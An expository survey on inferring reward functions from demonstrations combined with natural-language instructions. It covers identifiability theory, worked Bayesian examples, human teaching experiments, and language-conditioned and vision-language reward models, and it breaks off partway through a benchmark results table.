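# Combining Natural-Language Instructions with Demonstrations to Identify the Intended Reward

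## Why a demonstration fits many rewards, and what words add

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system infers the goal it should pursue from human evidence. One approach combines demonstrations with natural-language instructions. A person performs a task and also says something about it, and the system uses both to infer the goal. Engineers use these methods when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a rule that scores it.

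In this field, a goal is a reward function, which gives each state or step a number, and the learner tries to make the total high. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, and a demonstration is a trajectory that someone performs to teach the learner. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

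Copying the movements would be simpler than inferring a reward, and sometimes it is enough, but a reward may still be useful after the scene changes. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) say they want the specific reward so that they can predict what people will do in other settings, not just imitate them in the present one.

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero everywhere fits every demonstration. Under that reward, all actions are equally good.

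### The noisily rational demonstrator

A learner can reason from behaviour to reward only with some assumption about how the person chooses. The strictest assumption is that she always takes the best action. People make mistakes, so much of the field assumes a noisily rational demonstrator instead, who picks a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

P(trajectory | reward) ∝ exp(total reward)

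To get a probability, the learner divides the right-hand side by the sum of the same exponentials over every trajectory the person could have chosen. A trajectory worth one point more than another is then about 2.72 times as likely. Many versions multiply the total by a number β, which sets how noisy the person's choices are. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows her choices approach optimal. Cao and colleagues note that this short form of the formula suits deterministic environments, and that when outcomes depend partly on chance, the formula also includes the environment's transition probabilities as a factor.

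The noise is useful to the learner because the frequency of a demonstrator's mistakes shows how much worse the alternatives are, while a perfect demonstrator shows only which action is best. This extra information rules out some rewards, but many remain.

### What demonstrations leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) formalises this ambiguity. It treats a kind of evidence as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns what a learner with unlimited data would observe if that reward were the true one. For demonstrations, f(R) is the behaviour that R produces. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂), and these groups make up the invariance partition of f. With unlimited demonstrations, a learner can find the group that contains the true reward but cannot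 tell which member of the group it is.

One way to move around inside a group is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (zero for states that end the task), and change the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). Later terms cancel the same way until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every trajectory from the same starting state therefore loses the same amount, and a constant in the exponent cancels when the learner divides by the sum.

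Suppose a robot starts in a hall, with a doorway between it and the kitchen. The true reward is 1 for entering the kitchen, which ends the task, and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. Let the potential Φ be 2 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is then 1.8 for stepping from the hall into the doorway, −1 for going on into the kitchen, −0.2 for each step of waiting in the doorway, and −2 for turning back. This reward seems to favor the doorway, but it gives the same returns as the true reward: 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9 for walking straight to the kitchen, and 1.8 − 1.8 = 0 for waiting in the doorway forever. Demonstrations in this house at this discount factor cannot distinguish the two rewards, however many there are.

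The other standard example is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Whether demonstrations reveal the scale depends on the model of the person. A perfect demonstrator acts the same whether the kitchen is worth 1 or 100. A noisily rational demonstrator makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher, so her demonstrations reveal the scale if β is known. If the learner does not know β, the scale is ambiguous again, because a careful person with mild preferences acts just like a careless person with strong ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a wrong guess at the noise level only rescales the inferred reward.

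For a noisily rational demonstrator with known β, Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of change to the reward go undetected: potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. Later work has confirmed this ambiguity without reducing it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result to continuous states and actions, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity persists however rich the data.

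### Which words can help

With two sources of evidence, a learner can still confuse two reward functions only if neither source distinguishes them. Skalse and colleagues show that when each source distinguishes some pair that the other does not, the combination is strictly less ambiguous than either source alone. Any change to the reward that is undetectable using both sources is also undetectable using the first alone. But the second source reveals some changes that the first does not, so combining them leaves smaller groups of indistinguishable rewards. Skalse and colleagues also note that within a fixed environment, most of the sources they studied (policies, trajectories, returns and comparisons) appear to have similar kinds of ambiguity, which may limit the benefit of combining them. These sources don't include language, so whether its ambiguities differ needs a separate argument.

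Their Proposition 2.3 shows that if evidence g can be computed from evidence f, then g cannot distinguish any two rewards that f does not. For example, a person who tells the robot, "Go through the doorway, then into the kitchen," is listing the optimal actions. Anyone who fully knew her noisily rational behaviour could work out those actions and write the same sentence, so it leaves the same ambiguities as the behaviour, including whether she values the doorway itself. Suppose she says instead, "I want you in the kitchen, and I don't care about the doorway." The reward that values the doorway and the one that doesn't produce identical behaviour, but the sentence is true of only one, so it could not have been computed from the behaviour.

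This is the main theoretical reason to expect words to help, but the proposition has two limits. It assumes unlimited data, so with only three demonstrations, an instruction that only recites actions may still save a great deal of time. It also compares words with the person's complete behaviour, including what she would do in states she never enters. A perfect demonstrator who always turns left never shows what she would do in the right-hand corridor, and Skalse and colleagues find that the reward can vary greatly in such places. An instruction about that corridor would then be new evidence.

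Reward descriptions, which express how good or bad something is without specifying what to do, do not always narrow down the intended reward. For example, "I liked what I just did" does not rule out any of the rewards that fit the demonstration. The proposition still leaves open the possibility that other reward descriptions can distinguish between rewards that behaviour cannot, and researchers have compared reward descriptions with instructions in experiments.

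### Combining the two by Bayes' rule

Partitions deal in what is possible with endless data. For a handful of demonstrations and one remark, the learner needs probabilities. It starts with a set of candidate rewards, the reward functions it still considers possible, and gives each a prior probability. Bayes' rule then gives

P(reward | demonstrations, words) ∝ P(reward) × P(demonstrations | reward) × P(words | reward)

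The middle factor comes from the noisily rational model. The last factor requires a model of how likely the speaker would be to choose these words if this reward were what she wanted. Multiplying the factors assumes that the demonstrations and the words are independent given the reward.

The following invented example applies the rule. A robot arm carries coffee across a room and has two routes. The first keeps well clear of a laptop, passes close to a human and runs low over a table. The second passes right over the laptop, far from the human and clear of the table. The learner considers three candidate rewards, all equally likely at first: L (keep away from the laptop), H (stay near the human) and T (keep away from the table). A route earns 1 if it satisfies the candidate and 0 otherwise. The person demonstrates the first route five times. Each demonstration has probability e / (e + 1)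 = 0.731 under L and under H, and 0.269 under T. She also says "stay away", without saying from what. In this example, a person who held L or T would say this with probability 0.5, and a person who held H would say it with probability 0.05.

| Candidate | Probability of the shown route | After five demonstrations | Probability of "stay away" | After the words alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
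| L: keep away from the laptop | 0.731 | 0.498 | 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.904 |
| H: stay near the human | 0.731 | 0.498 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.090 |
| T: keep away from the table | 0.269 | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.006 |

Each demonstration multiplies the odds of L against T by 2.72, so five multiply them by about 148. The odds of L against H stay at one to one however many demonstrations she gives. The phrase multiplies the odds of L against H by ten and leaves the odds of L against T unchanged. Together, the demonstrations and the phrase distinguish L, H and T from one another. The demonstrations settle what she wanted the arm to stay away from, and the phrase, though vague, settles the choice between L and H.

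The result depends on the speaker model. If a person who held H would say "stay away" with probability 0.25 (perhaps meaning the laptop, or the edge of the table), the final probability of L falls from 0.904 to 0.664. The result also depends on the assumed noise level. Misjudging β does not harm a learner that has many demonstrations and no words, because the error only changes the scale of the inferred reward. In the joint rule, however, β also sets the weight of the demonstrations relative to the words. At β = 0.1, the same five demonstrations are only weak evidence against T, and the final probabilities are 0.586 for L, 0.059 for H and 0.355 for T.

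Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in an ordinary conversation, because people talk about what they have just done. Suppose the speaker says "stay away" to describe the route she has just shown, which does stay away from the laptop. Given the route, she would be equally likely to say this whatever she wanted, so the last factor should drop out. The correct answer would then be the one after five demonstrations, 0.498 for L and 0.498 for H. A learner that multiplied anyway would report 0.904, even though the words added no information about the reward. The general form of the rule replaces P(words | reward) with P(words | reward, demonstrations), which is always valid but considerably harder to model.

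### Demonstrations from more than one environment

The results so far hold for one fixed environment, so they don't show that only words can break the tie between L and H. Cao and colleagues studied what happens when the learner observes the same preferences in two environments.

They assume entropy regularisation, which means that the demonstrator gets a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping her choices random. This yields a form of noisy rationality in which every action has some positive probability. For one environment they write down every reward that fits an observed policy π (a policy gives the probability of each action in each state):

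f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v at the next state)

The learner can choose any function v from states to numbers, and each choice gives a different reward with the same behaviour. This is because the policy provides too few facts to determine the reward. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values. The probabilities of the k actions in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent facts, leaving n unknowns. In their account, the underlying cause is that behaviour mixes what a person gets now with what she expects to get later.

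A second environment can help distinguish those rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that if two demonstrators share a reward function but face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors, their behaviour can determine the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect any choice. The theorem requires the environments to be "value-distinguishing": a shaping change that leaves behaviour unchanged in the first environment can equal one that leaves behaviour unchanged in the second only if at least one of the two functions that generate these changes is constant. With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations in 2n unknowns, so the condition holds when the available actions have sufficiently varied effects. Changing only the appearance of a room would not satisfy it, because the actions would have the same effects as before.

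In the coffee example, the remedy is to put the laptop beside the human and ask for more demonstrations. L and H now favour opposite routes, and each demonstration of the route that avoids both multiplies the odds of L against H by 2.72. Three such demonstrations shift the odds more than the phrase did, and two shift them slightly less. Whether demonstrations can tell these rewards apart therefore depends on the room. Still, rearranging the room takes more effort than saying two words, and somebody has to know which rearrangement would help. Cao and colleagues also assume exact knowledge of both policies and of λ, and they warn that when the equations are close to degenerate, small errors in estimating the policies can make the answer unreliable.

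Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study how to choose teaching environments in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They consider four kinds of feedback (demonstrations, comparisons between trajectories, corrections and emergency stops) and prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. This happens because some differences between features, the measurable aspects of behaviour that a reward may depend on, never show up in any trajectory possible in that environment. In their example, two small grids have the same features and true reward but different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid also works in the second, but one learned only in the second may fail in the first.

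Their algorithm chooses environments by how many new constraints each one adds on the reward, then chooses the feedback within them. In a simulation with 50 grid layouts, 10 of them held out from teaching, the rewards it produced led to no loss on the held-out layouts with any type of feedback. Spreading the same amount of feedback evenly over the training layouts did leave some loss. The simulated teacher knew the true reward and the workings of every training layout, and the reward was a weighted sum of features the learner already had. The result is therefore closer to an upper bound on good teaching than a prediction of performance in a real home. It still illustrates that the choice of environments can matter as much as the amount of feedback.

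### When the ambiguity matters

Often the leftover ambiguity does no harm. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person is noisily rational, every reward the learner cannot rule out ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The learner will therefore act well whichever of these rewards it ends up with. If the person is perfectly optimal, the guarantee is weaker. The learned reward has the right optimal policies but may rank the rest wrongly, which could hurt a learner that never quite reaches the optimum. Either guarantee can fail if the model of the person is wrong. A mistaken noise level is tolerable, but Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error about the person's discount factor or how the environment works can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

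In the hall and kitchen example, the doorway reward leads to the same behavior as the true reward at γ = 0.9, but not when the robot is less patient. At γ = 0.5, a robot with the true reward still goes to the kitchen. Under the doorway reward, going to the kitchen is worth 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 and waiting in the doorway forever is worth 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, so the robot stays in the doorway.

Changed dynamics can do the same through S′-redistribution. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, each truly worth 1. A false reward of −99 for the first and 101 for the second has the same average, so no demonstration in that environment can rule it out. If the odds shift from 50:50 to 60:40 in favour of the first outcome, the average under the false reward drops to −19. Skalse and Abate show that, however slight the change in dynamics, two reward functions in the same group can be as far apart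 in the new environment as any two reward functions can be, a distance of 1 on their scale.

These worst-case results show that some reward in the group would fail, but not that a learner would choose it. A learner biased towards simple rewards has little reason to settle on −99 and 101. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the two-outcome example also requires a reward that depends on how a step turns out. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution disappears. The doorway reward does not need to depend on the outcome. A learner also may not need to identify the reward fully to transfer to a new scene. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that demonstrations from environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even without full identification.

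For the coffee robot, confusing L with H matters only if someone moves the furniture. In the original room, the same route is best under both rewards, so a learner that confuses them still serves coffee without incident. Once the laptop is beside the human, the arm should go wide under L but move in close under H. A learner that has only the demonstrations gives the two routes even odds, and a trained reward model with the same evidence may learn a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training demonstrations but is no part of what the person wanted. Adding the instruction "stay away" makes the odds ten to one in favour of the wide route.

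## How people teach by words and by demonstration

The joint rule needs a model of how a person acts when she wants something and a model of what she says about it. Psychologists can test such models by having one person teach another which objects to collect in a simple game. The psychologists choose the reward function, so they can check afterwards how much of it the learner picked up.

### A collecting game with two ways to teach

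In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) recruited people online and paired each learner with a teacher. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen with four clusters of five objects, enough time to visit one cluster. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. Its shape determined the sign (circles positive, triangles zero, squares negative) and its colour determined the size. For half the players, a pink circle was worth 8 to 10 points and a cyan circle much less. For the other half, yellow took the place of pink. Learners saw the shapes and colours but not the points, and found out only their total after each of the ten rounds.

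After each round, "Chat" teachers typed as many messages as they liked, but the learner could not reply. "Demo" teachers replayed the same round while the learner watched. The demo teachers' scores did not count, so they could pick up a worthless object to teach the learner something. Teachers with "Full" visibility saw the learner's screen next to one that showed every object's points. Teachers with "Partial" visibility saw only the points, so they could not tell which objects looked pink or round to the learner. For comparison, some people played alone, either with the points in view or with only the shapes and colours.

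| Group | Pairs or solo players | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo, points in view | 56 | 168 | 27 |
| Demo, Partial visibility | 47 | 105 | 35 |
| Chat, Full visibility | 42 | 100 | 49 |
| Demo, Full visibility | 36 | 98 | 52 |
| Chat, Partial visibility | 39 | 59 | 39 |
| Solo, shapes and colours only | 55 | 59 | 49 |

Taking away the shared view lowered the Chat pairs' scores by 41 points, to about the level of people who had no teacher. The Demo pairs scored 7 points higher without it, though that difference is smaller than its standard error of about 10. Demonstration still works because the learner translates the teacher's actions into their own view of the task. A teacher who sees only numbers still steers towards the high ones, and the learner sees her collecting circles.

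The messages show why language failed with Partial visibility. With a shared view, teachers stated rules, such as "pink is high positive, turquoise circle is low positive". Shape words made up 11.1% of what they typed and colour words 13.0%. With Partial visibility, those shares fell to 0.2% and 1.7%, and teachers gave positions and scores instead, as in "first one was -7, the others were small amounts 2,1,1". Such a message describes four objects from a finished round, and the learner still has to work out what the good ones had in common.

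### Precise words and robust demonstrations

Chat and Demo pairs with Full visibility scored almost the same, but the learners had learned different things. Sumers and colleagues estimated what each learner valued using a method close to IRL. They fitted weights on 19 features (four colours, three shapes and the twelve combinations) to each learner's choices in the last three rounds. Demo learners put more weight on circles in general. Only Chat learners whose teachers had Full visibility put about the right weight on pink circles.

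Suppose a teacher collects three circles and scores 18, because two are worth 8 and one is worth 2. The learner can see that circles are good, but not how the 18 points are divided among them. If the teacher types that a pink circle is worth twice a white one, the learner can rule out most of the possible divisions. Sumers and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and precision: demonstration conveys the general outline regardless of what the teacher can see, while language conveys finer detail if teacher and learner share the features it refers to.

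Precise instructions could also be incomplete. One teacher wrote about yellow circles four times before adding "any other circles too". Many Chat teachers with Full visibility named the most valuable objects at once but mentioned only later, if ever, that triangles are worthless. This omission mattered because a learner who hears only that pink is good has reason to collect pink triangles. Learners in every teaching condition kept a weak preference for pink itself, but the teachers' omissions cannot be the whole cause, because the Demo learners had it too. A system that learns rewards from instructions should not assume a feature is unimportant just because the person has not mentioned it yet.

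Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then correcting details in words. No pair in their experiment could use both, so this remains a proposal.

### Harder rules

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran two new experiments for the journal version, *Show or tell?*, using a simpler scoring system. Every object was worth +1 or −1 and had three features: blue or pink, square or triangle, solid or hollow. That makes eight kinds of object and 2⁸ = 256 possible reward functions. The experiments varied the complexity of the rule that determined an object's value. In the simplest condition, the rule depended on one feature, such as all blue objects being good. An intermediate rule might make solid pink and hollow blue objects good and the rest bad. No reward that adds a weight for colour to a weight for fill can express this rule, because the good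 pair and the bad pair contain the same features, so the learner has to consider how the features are combined.

After ten rounds, 208 learners said what each kind of object was worth. Those taught through language answered more accurately than those taught by demonstration, and their lead grew as the rules became more complex. In the fitted model, having a language teacher multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rules, 2.3 for intermediate ones and 3.6 for the hardest. Learners who had only demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. If a teacher happened to collect mostly triangles, for example, a learner might conclude that triangles were good and everything else was bad. The statistical evidence for this simplification is weak (p = 0.045), but it is a plausible way for a person to learn a spurious correlation.

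The other experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the features from half the teachers, much as in 2020. This again hurt teaching by language but not by demonstration. Language teachers who could see only which objects were good wrote more but achieved less. Even with the simplest rules, their learners scored lower than those who watched demonstrations. One such teacher spelled out the value of every object in every round, so it was possible to convey the information, but few people would go to that trouble. At intermediate complexity, demonstrators rated the game easy while the people watching them rated it hard, which fits the idea that demonstration leaves the learner to find the rule.

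These results concern rules that people can state in a few words. As Sumers and colleagues point out, teachers of dance, sport and surgery rely on demonstration even though they have large specialised vocabularies. Some of the failed conversations might have succeeded if the learners had been able to ask questions.

### Simulated teachers and students

People in these games already speak English, so the advantage of language might come from words they already share. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) avoided this by training pairs of neural networks that began with no common code. The teacher network knew how many points each colour and shape earned, from −6 to 6 for colours and from −3 to 3 for shapes. The student had to pick the best of three objects, but the teacher did not know which three. A language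 teacher could send up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, all initially meaningless. A demonstration teacher could send two examples, each consisting of three objects and the best choice among them.

Yu and colleagues made the task harder by raising the number of colours and shapes from three each to six each, which increased the number of ways to assign the points from 36 to 518,400. Each pair trained on 128,000 games drawn from 80% of the assignments and was tested on the rest. With three colours and three shapes, demonstration did better than language on the unseen assignments. Demonstration got steadily worse as colours and shapes were added, while language got slightly worse only at six of each. With more features, the number of possible examples grows much faster than the number of useful generalisations such as "red is good".

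In a further test, Yu and colleagues cut the share of assignments used in training to as little as 5%. Students taught by demonstration did no better than chance, while those taught by language stayed well above it, even though their teachers used only two different messages. Two messages are too few to describe a whole assignment, so each must have stood for a broad pattern. The researchers present this as a test of less competent teachers, but the student trained with the teacher, so it also had less varied experience.

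Language's advantage on hard tasks agrees with the human results and suggests that inherited vocabulary does not fully explain why language helps. Demonstration's advantage on easy tasks is less likely to carry over to people. It arose because the language pair had overfitted to the roughly 29 assignments it trained on, and English speakers do not have to invent a code from 29 examples. In the human experiments, when the teacher could see the features, language did at least as well as demonstration even on the simplest rules. Yu and colleagues limit their prediction to cases without established conventions and acknowledge that neural networks probably learn very differently from people and develop codes unlike human language.

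### Showing a task and doing it

The noisily rational model treats a demonstrator as someone who is simply doing the task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, asked what happens when she is trying to teach. Their model has three steps. P_do is the usual noisily rational choice, and P_observe is what a learner would infer by Bayes' rule from watching it. A person who is showing the task picks trajectories according to how well they would lead that learner to the true reward:

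P_show(trajectory | reward) ∝ P_observe(reward | trajectory)^α

At α = 0, the teacher picks a trajectory at random, and as α grows, she chooses the most informative one more often. By the same logic, 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2.

In the coffee example, five demonstrations of the same route could not distinguish L (keep away from the laptop) from H (stay near the human). Suppose a third route is also available, which keeps clear of the laptop, stays far from the human and runs low over the table. Someone who wants L and is just carrying coffee has no preference between the original route and the new one, and takes each with probability 0.42. If she is trying to show the learner what she wants, with α = 5, she takes the new one with probability 0.85. What the learner should conclude from a single demonstration therefore depends on whether it assumes she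 is just carrying coffee or trying to teach.

| Route seen | Assumption about the person | L | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New route | Doing | 0.499 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| New route | Showing | 0.945 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Original route | Doing | 0.349 | 0.476 | 0.175 |
| Original route | Showing | 0.132 | 0.867 | 0.002 |

Real demonstrators behave somewhat like this. In one experiment, Ho and colleagues asked 59 people to move to one of three goals on a grid. On average, those whose bonus depended on a partner working out the goal chose a route that distinguished it from the other two in 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those paid for reaching it.

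Another experiment, with 58 people, used coloured tiles that were either safe or carried a two-point penalty. People who were only doing the task went straight to the goal. People who were demonstrating the task wandered over several safe colours and looped back across them, revisiting 1.38 squares per round, compared with 0.10 for those only doing it. They lost no more points than the others. An ordinary IRL algorithm, which assumes that the person it observes is only doing the task, recovered the true reward better from the demonstrators' routes than from the others'. Ho and colleagues had constrained the algorithm so that no tile except the goal could be worth more than zero. Without that constraint, it might have inferred from the looping that the safe tiles earned points.

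The researchers then showed all 464 of these demonstrations to new participants and told some of them that the person was trying to teach. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) reports that demonstrations made to teach raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of about 1.5, while being told that the person was trying to teach raised them by a factor of only 1.14. In a later task about how certain tiles worked, demonstrations made to teach more than doubled the odds, and knowing their purpose made no difference (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020, *Communication in Action*). In these tasks, most of the benefit came from the teacher's choice of route, and a learner could get it without modelling the teacher's intentions.

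People do not always teach this way. In the 2023 collecting game, 75% of demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score, and in 2020 Sumers and colleagues found no clear teaching strategy in the rest. The eight-second limit may have discouraged detours. Collecting the best objects also reveals a lot on its own, whereas the shortest path across Ho's grid might touch hardly any coloured tiles.

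This makes it risky for a learner to assume that every demonstration is meant to teach. If the person with the coffee wants L but is only doing the task, she takes the original route 42% of the time. When she does, a learner that assumes she is teaching gives H a probability of 0.867, while the plain model gives it 0.476.

A learner can tell from a few words which kind of demonstration it is watching. Ho and colleagues discuss a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult, while tidying up, placed a block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds then received similar blocks that were not magnetic. They tried harder to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the adult had first said, "Look, watch this." If the adult had placed the block deliberately but without addressing them, they tried no harder than if it had seemed to fall by accident.

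## Reward models that take an instruction as input

The learners in these games already knew what "pink" and "circle" meant, but a machine has to learn how words relate to what its camera records. A language-conditioned reward model is a learned function that takes a written task and a state or trajectory, and returns a score. Researchers can train one on demonstrations of many tasks, each paired with its command, and then give it a command for a task that nobody has demonstrated.

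In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model that takes an instruction as input, using simulated household robots. They called their method language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL). A common approach at the time was to train a policy that mapped a command straight to actions, but the right actions can differ between houses. In their example, the command "go to the fruit bowl" might require turning left and crossing the hall in one house, and going straight on through the kitchen in another. The policy has to both interpret the command and find the route, and in a new house it can't learn the route by trial and error.

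A reward for the same command could stay the same in every house. It might be a fruit bowl detector that gives a high number when the bowl is in view. The robot can then find a route by planning or by trial and error, but it has to plan or practise again in each new house. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may be preferable when there is no time for this or when practising would be unsafe.

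### How LC-RL learns from commands and demonstrations

LC-RL starts with an untrained neural network. In each round of training, the program picks a task at random, along with its command and demonstrations. It works out how a noisily rational agent would behave if the network's current reward for that command were the true one, and how often this agent would take each action in each state. It then compares these visits with the demonstrator's and adjusts the network's weights θ:

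change in θ ∝ Σ (visits in the demonstrations − visits under the current reward) × ∇r

The sum runs over all states and actions, and ∇r is the change in the weights that would most increase the reward for that state, action and command. The update therefore raises the reward where the demonstrator visits more often than the agent would and lowers it where she visits less often. When the visits match, the update is zero. This is the usual learning rule for the noisily rational model, except that a single network covers every task and takes the command as an input.

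Suppose the fruit bowl in one house is on the kitchen table. A reward for bowls and a reward for tables fit the demonstrations of "go to the fruit bowl" in that house equally well, so the network may learn to reward both. In a second house, the bowl is in the living room and the kitchen table is empty. All the demonstrations there end at the bowl, while an agent with the current reward would end half its trips at the bowl and half at the table. Subtracting the agent's visits from the demonstrated ones gives +0.5 at the bowl and −0.5 at the table, so the update raises the reward for the bowl and lowers it for the table.

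The shared command makes this correction possible. Cao and colleagues' theorem about two environments assumes that the demonstrators in both have the same reward. In LC-RL, the learner uses the command to identify which demonstrations share a goal.

For one reward function to work in many houses, it must depend on the robot's view and not on its map coordinates, which mean something different in each house. LC-RL's network takes four small images, one for each compass direction. Each pixel carries a label for its object type, so the network has to connect the word "bowl" with the right label but does not have to recognise a bowl in a photograph. Training requires a complete map of every house to compute the visits exactly, but the trained reward function can score a view without one.

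### What transferred to new houses

Fu and colleagues used 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts. In about half, the robot had to go to a room or object, and in the rest it had to move an object somewhere. The ten demonstrations for each task came from a planner with access to the true reward, rather than from a person. The researchers trained the network on 1,004 tasks and tested it on two sets: 236 tasks with new combinations of objects and places in the training houses, and 173 tasks in houses not used in training.

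| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to copy optimal actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Reward from adversarial imitation | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| LC-RL | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward network trained on the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

In new houses, LC-RL succeeded about four times as often as the copied policy, which never completed a task that involved moving an object. The copied policy also did badly on the tasks it was trained on, so poor transfer to new houses can't explain the whole gap. Fu and colleagues suspect that a single network struggles to learn routes through so many houses from commands that state only the goal.

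The adversarial method trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses the network's output as a reward. This method did as well as LC-RL on the training tasks but worse in new houses. Two learned rewards can therefore reproduce the training behaviour equally well but transfer differently, as we would expect from the theory of partial identifiability. A similar network that learned directly from the true reward (last row) scored 29 points higher in new houses than LC-RL, which had to infer the reward from demonstrations.

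All the reward-based results in the table come from an exact planner with a full map of the test house. When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, LC-RL's success rate in new houses fell from 36.4% to 8.0%, about the same as the copied policy's. Much of this drop came from the difficulty of finding the goal at all, since even the network trained on the true reward reached only 9.2%.

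To help DQN find the goal, Fu and colleagues added potential shaping, using the true value of each state as Φ. This raised the success rate to 57.5% for the network trained on the true reward but only to 14.9% for LC-RL, so the inferred rewards must also have been a problem. The researchers point to small, meaningless variations in these rewards. An exact planner ignores the variations because the large reward at the goal outweighs them, but a robot that has not yet found the goal may follow them. Because the variations hardly affected what an optimal agent would do, the demonstrations did little to remove them.

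Another common mistake was to give the reward when the robot had carried the object to the destination but had not put it down. Newer models make a similar mistake.

### Fixed commands and narrated demonstrations

LC-RL's commands left little room for interpretation. A program generated them from a preset grammar, in forms such as "go to X" and "move X to Y". Fu and colleagues excluded directions such as "turn left, walk down the hallway" because these would tell the robot which actions to take. Some commands were still ambiguous. One house had two beds, so "move the cup to the bed" could mean either one, and the robot could not ask which. The experiment shows that a network can learn to connect goal words with rewards, but it does not test hints, omissions or vague remarks.

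According to Fu and colleagues, the closest earlier work was a 2015 method by MacGlashan and co-authors, which also used IRL to learn rewards from English commands. That method required people to design an extensive set of symbolic reward functions by hand, whereas LC-RL learned its reward function from labelled images.

*Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki, 2018) used less regimented language. Teachers wore a camera and microphone and described their actions as they performed them, for example "I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle". Software transcribed the speech and split the video into separate demonstrations where the sentence changed. The method then trained a detector to score how well an image matched a description such as "the coke can is on top of the book".

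The detector had to score the last frames of a demonstration higher than the first. The can and the book appear in both, so the detector could not rely on their presence alone and had to learn something about their positions. The words identify the two objects that matter, and the demonstration shows what "on top of" looks like. Tung and colleagues report that 14 demonstrations were enough to improve considerably on a model trained on still photographs. They then used the detectors as rewards to train simulated robots to pick up and place objects.

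### Scoring robot videos with general models

LC-RL learned its small vocabulary from scratch, but many recent systems start from a vision-language model (VLM) already trained on large amounts of images and text. An engineer can use a VLM to rate how well a robot did from a task description and a video, without first collecting demonstrations of that task.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, surveyed models that score how far a robot has got with a task. They found that most of these models take the goal in words, even though words can leave out physical details, especially in long tasks. They also note that a model could ignore the instruction and still produce a plausible series of scores, because later frames in a successful video usually show more progress. Researchers can check for this by pairing the same video with a different instruction,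 which should change the score.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, used altered instructions both to train and to test reward models. Most of their videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations with instructions. All of these demonstrations were successful, so the researchers created examples of failure by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns full marks for that task, but only partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and no credit for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short and kept the original instruction. Finally, they added videos from RoboArena, a set of robot evaluations that includes real failures, with scores from human evaluators.

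The resulting benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples. A model scores each one from 1 (no progress towards the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). The measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. The overall figure averages the errors for the 23 video sources, with equal weight for each. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

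Lee and colleagues tested 20 existing VLMs and two they had trained themselves, RoboReward 4B and 8B, which have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Rank | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
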